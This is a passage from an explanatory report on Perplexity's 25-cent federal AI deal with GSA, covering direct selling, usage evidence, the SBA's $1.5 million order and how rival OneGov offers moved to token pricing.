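Washington Technology noted that Perplexity's direct contract was an exception among more than a dozen OneGov agreements. The company had registered as a federal contractor in July 2025, less than four months before the contract began, according to HigherGov.

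Selling directly could matter more to Perplexity once the 25-cent price ends, because the company would keep all of any higher price and would already be dealing with the customer. But Perplexity, which registered with fewer than 500 employees, has to do the integration and compliance work that a reseller would otherwise handle, or find partners to do it.

Perplexity was the first company to take the direct route, and GSA has since used it again. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reported a deal in October 2026 with a Maryland firm whose name is easily confused with that of GSA's own USAi service. But Perplexity's largest competitors have not needed the direct route. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their resellers when they agreed new terms that autumn.

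### Stated aims and the commercial reading

Ma explained the free protections by arguing that federal staff were already using AI. To explain the paid deal, Perplexity's executives cited the administration's agenda more. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive, said the company was proud to support President Trump's AI Action Plan by giving federal employees answers they could check. Ma said agencies should have the best American AI in 2025 without having to wait.

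Ma spoke more openly about Perplexity's commercial interests in Fox Business' *US government strikes first-of-its-kind AI deal with Perplexity*, predicting that the government's need for advanced AI "will only increase" and calling Perplexity "a natural partner". The company also told Fox Business that it hoped for more federal deals.

The market Perplexity hoped to enter was growing fast. According to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, the money agencies had committed to AI contracts rose from $675 million to $7.2 billion between 2024 and 2026. An analysis by Brookings, a think tank, gives the same starting figure and compares about 20 months of contracts with the following 30. The second period's extra length explains only a small part of a tenfold rise.

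Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, has made the best-known case against prices like Perplexity's. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she argues that a nominal price makes a purchase look almost free of risk, while the real costs come later. Staff build the tool into their work while it is cheap, so when the price rises, the agency has to weigh the new bill against the disruption of switching, and the seller knows this. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote. Federal purchasing rules already warn about sellers that bid below cost to win business and recover the money afterwards.

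The argument is sound in general, but it probably applies less strongly to Perplexity than to a chatbot where staff keep long-running projects. Someone who uses Perplexity to look up published research can switch to another search tool and lose very little. Connections to an agency's SharePoint files or Outlook mail would be harder to replace. Perplexity also offers federal staff a free public site, which weakens its hold on customers. If that offer continues, some employees could use the site when their agency stops paying, though without access to internal files. The argument also depends on staff using the product enough to form a habit.

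GSA argues for the discounts on the grounds that agencies that buy separately pay different prices for the same software and waste the government's bargaining power. Laura Stanton, acting head of GSA's acquisition service, said in August 2026 that OneGov had saved $1.6 billion. Birgit Smeltzer, who runs its office for technology products, told FedScoop that the AI offers alone accounted for $1.4 billion. These figures depend heavily on what agencies would otherwise have bought, because an agency that would never have paid $72,000 for Perplexity does not save that amount by getting it for 25 cents.

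Federal officials have also described benefits to sellers. A senior GSA official told Fox Business that the deal would help AI grow in the United States because wider use would help Perplexity develop its systems. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected companies to use data from the promotional period to set later prices. He thought this would make prices more transparent and did not expect them to stay at $1.

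In January 2026 Perplexity tried a similar approach with law enforcement and public safety agencies, offering each a free year of Enterprise Pro for up to 200 users, according to C# Corner's *Perplexity Launches Enterprise AI Offering for Public Safety Organizations* (2026). Larger deployments got a discount. Most American police forces are local and can't use the GSA deal, so this opened a second market. The user limit and the paid option for departments that want more also make this offer look more like a trial than the federal one. The free year will end for the first departments to join in early 2027, shortly before the federal offer expires.

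### How much do agencies use it?

Most claims of heavy use come from Perplexity. In November 2025 it said that tens of thousands of federal users relied on its platform, including for "decisions of national importance". In the announcement as Sharma reported it, Perplexity did not say how often someone had to use the service to count as a user. GSA had only just announced the paid product, so nearly all of these people must have been using the public site or other subscriptions.

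Beejoli Shah, a Perplexity spokesperson, told Washington Technology that use of the government offering rose among all agencies during the 43-day government shutdown that autumn. Shah gave no numbers, and the free protections were only a few weeks old, so use may have grown from a small base. The rise is therefore weak evidence that agencies had come to depend on the offering.

In May 2026, Smeltzer said agencies had placed more than 120 orders under GSA's AI deals, making AI tools available to about 3.4 million people. She did not break these figures down by company, and many of those people may never have opened the tools. OpenAI, by comparison, told FedScoop that it had over a million users across federal, state and local government.

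Reporting from the summer of 2026 suggests that Perplexity's share was small. FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity* found pilots at the Departments of Justice and Labor but no widespread use. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said that "there hasn't been a huge demand for Perplexity" among employees, while she said of Claude that "everybody wants it". Zimmer speaks for only one department, which already offered its staff Claude and Gemini. Perplexity had only its lower-level security certification at the time, so some agencies may have been waiting for the upgrade that came in October.

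Spending records are a poor guide to how many agencies took the 25-cent offer, because agencies generally don't have to report such small purchases to the federal contracts database. Dozens of them could have ordered the product without any public record of it. The records can still show whether any agency has paid more.

HigherGov's *47QTCA26D000N-47QACA26F0268* (2026) lists an SBA order for "Perplexity Tokens and Licenses" that began on 15 June 2026. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill use. The SBA committed about $1.5 million for the first year and can extend the order to five years, for a total of nearly $7.6 million. That total is exactly five times the first year's amount, so the annual cost appears to stay flat if the SBA uses every extension.

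The SBA spent $1.5 million on Perplexity's services when it could have ordered the workplace product for 25 cents, most likely because it wanted something the 25-cent offer doesn't include. It may have bought more advanced licences, or tokens to run its own software. In GovCIO Media & Research's *SBA Sees AI as the ‘Great Equalizer’ for Small Businesses*, the agency's chief information officer, Hartley Caldwell, described an AI agent on its website and pilots of new services for lenders and developers. He said the SBA was working with Perplexity and other companies, but the article doesn't specify which company's technology each service uses.

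The SBA is the best example so far of free or cheap use turning into revenue. Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, said in Nextgov/FCW's *SBA partners with Perplexity to launch $25M Main Street AI Accelerator* (2026) that the agency was already using Perplexity Enterprise internally before the two worked together on a programme for small businesses. Under that programme, announced in the same month as the order, Perplexity offered up to 100,000 firms with SBA-backed loans $250 each in credits for Computer, its system that carries out tasks using a company's other software. The programme gives Perplexity a route to customers far beyond the agency. The credits have a total face value of up to $25 million, but they probably cost Perplexity less to provide.

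HigherGov lists the SBA's order as openly competed, with one bid. The single bid may be a result of direct selling. GSA says agencies buying through OneGov must still follow the normal ordering rules, including getting quotes. But an agency that requests a product by name may well get only one offer if the maker is the only seller, whereas several resellers could compete to supply the same software.

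For Perplexity, $1.5 million a year is a real gain from a market it entered in 2025, but it is about 0.02% of the $7.2 billion that IBM reported for federal AI contracts.

### What rivals' new prices mean for renewal

Perplexity's offer was the last and cheapest of five similar ones. GSA announced OpenAI's in early August (GSA, 2025) and Anthropic's six days later. *Introducing 'Gemini for Government'* (Dahut, 2025) presented Google's that same month, and GSA added xAI's in September. By late November 2026, two of the five no longer had flat promotional prices, according to GSA's buying page.

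| Company | Announced | Original price | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 August 2025 | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | 12 August 2025 | $1 (later listed as $1 per user) | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google | 21 August 2025 | 47 cents per agency | 47 cents per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI | 25 September 2025 | 42 cents per organisation | 42 cents per agency until March 2027 |
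| Perplexity | 19 November 2025 | 25 cents per agency | 25 cents per agency until March 2027 |

GSA called OpenAI's September 2026 agreement the first in the next phase of its AI strategy. Agencies now pay OpenAI for what they use, at a discount fixed for 27 months. Anthropic made the same change in October, with no minimum purchase. An agency with few users could pay very little under these terms, but the bill is hard to predict. The research firm Forrester warned that a small group of heavy users can account for much of the cost (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

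Perplexity has good reason to follow its rivals. Under a flat price per agency, every extra search brings in no revenue but costs the company money, either to run its own model or to pay another company for one. The SBA's order, which combines licences with tokens at a fixed price, may show what comes next. That arrangement would let Perplexity charge for heavy use while giving the agency a predictable bill.

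GSA could also extend the 25-cent offer for a few months, as it did with Google's. Neither GSA nor Perplexity appears to have announced a renewal by early December 2026. GSA told Wilkinson it would renew agreements "where appropriate", and Smeltzer told FedScoop that GSA considers which offers "may not have taken flight so much". Public evidence suggests Perplexity's could be one of those. Its Schedule contract would remain in place after the promotion ended, but the company would then have to persuade agencies to pay a normal price for a product that many of their employees had not requested when it was almost free.
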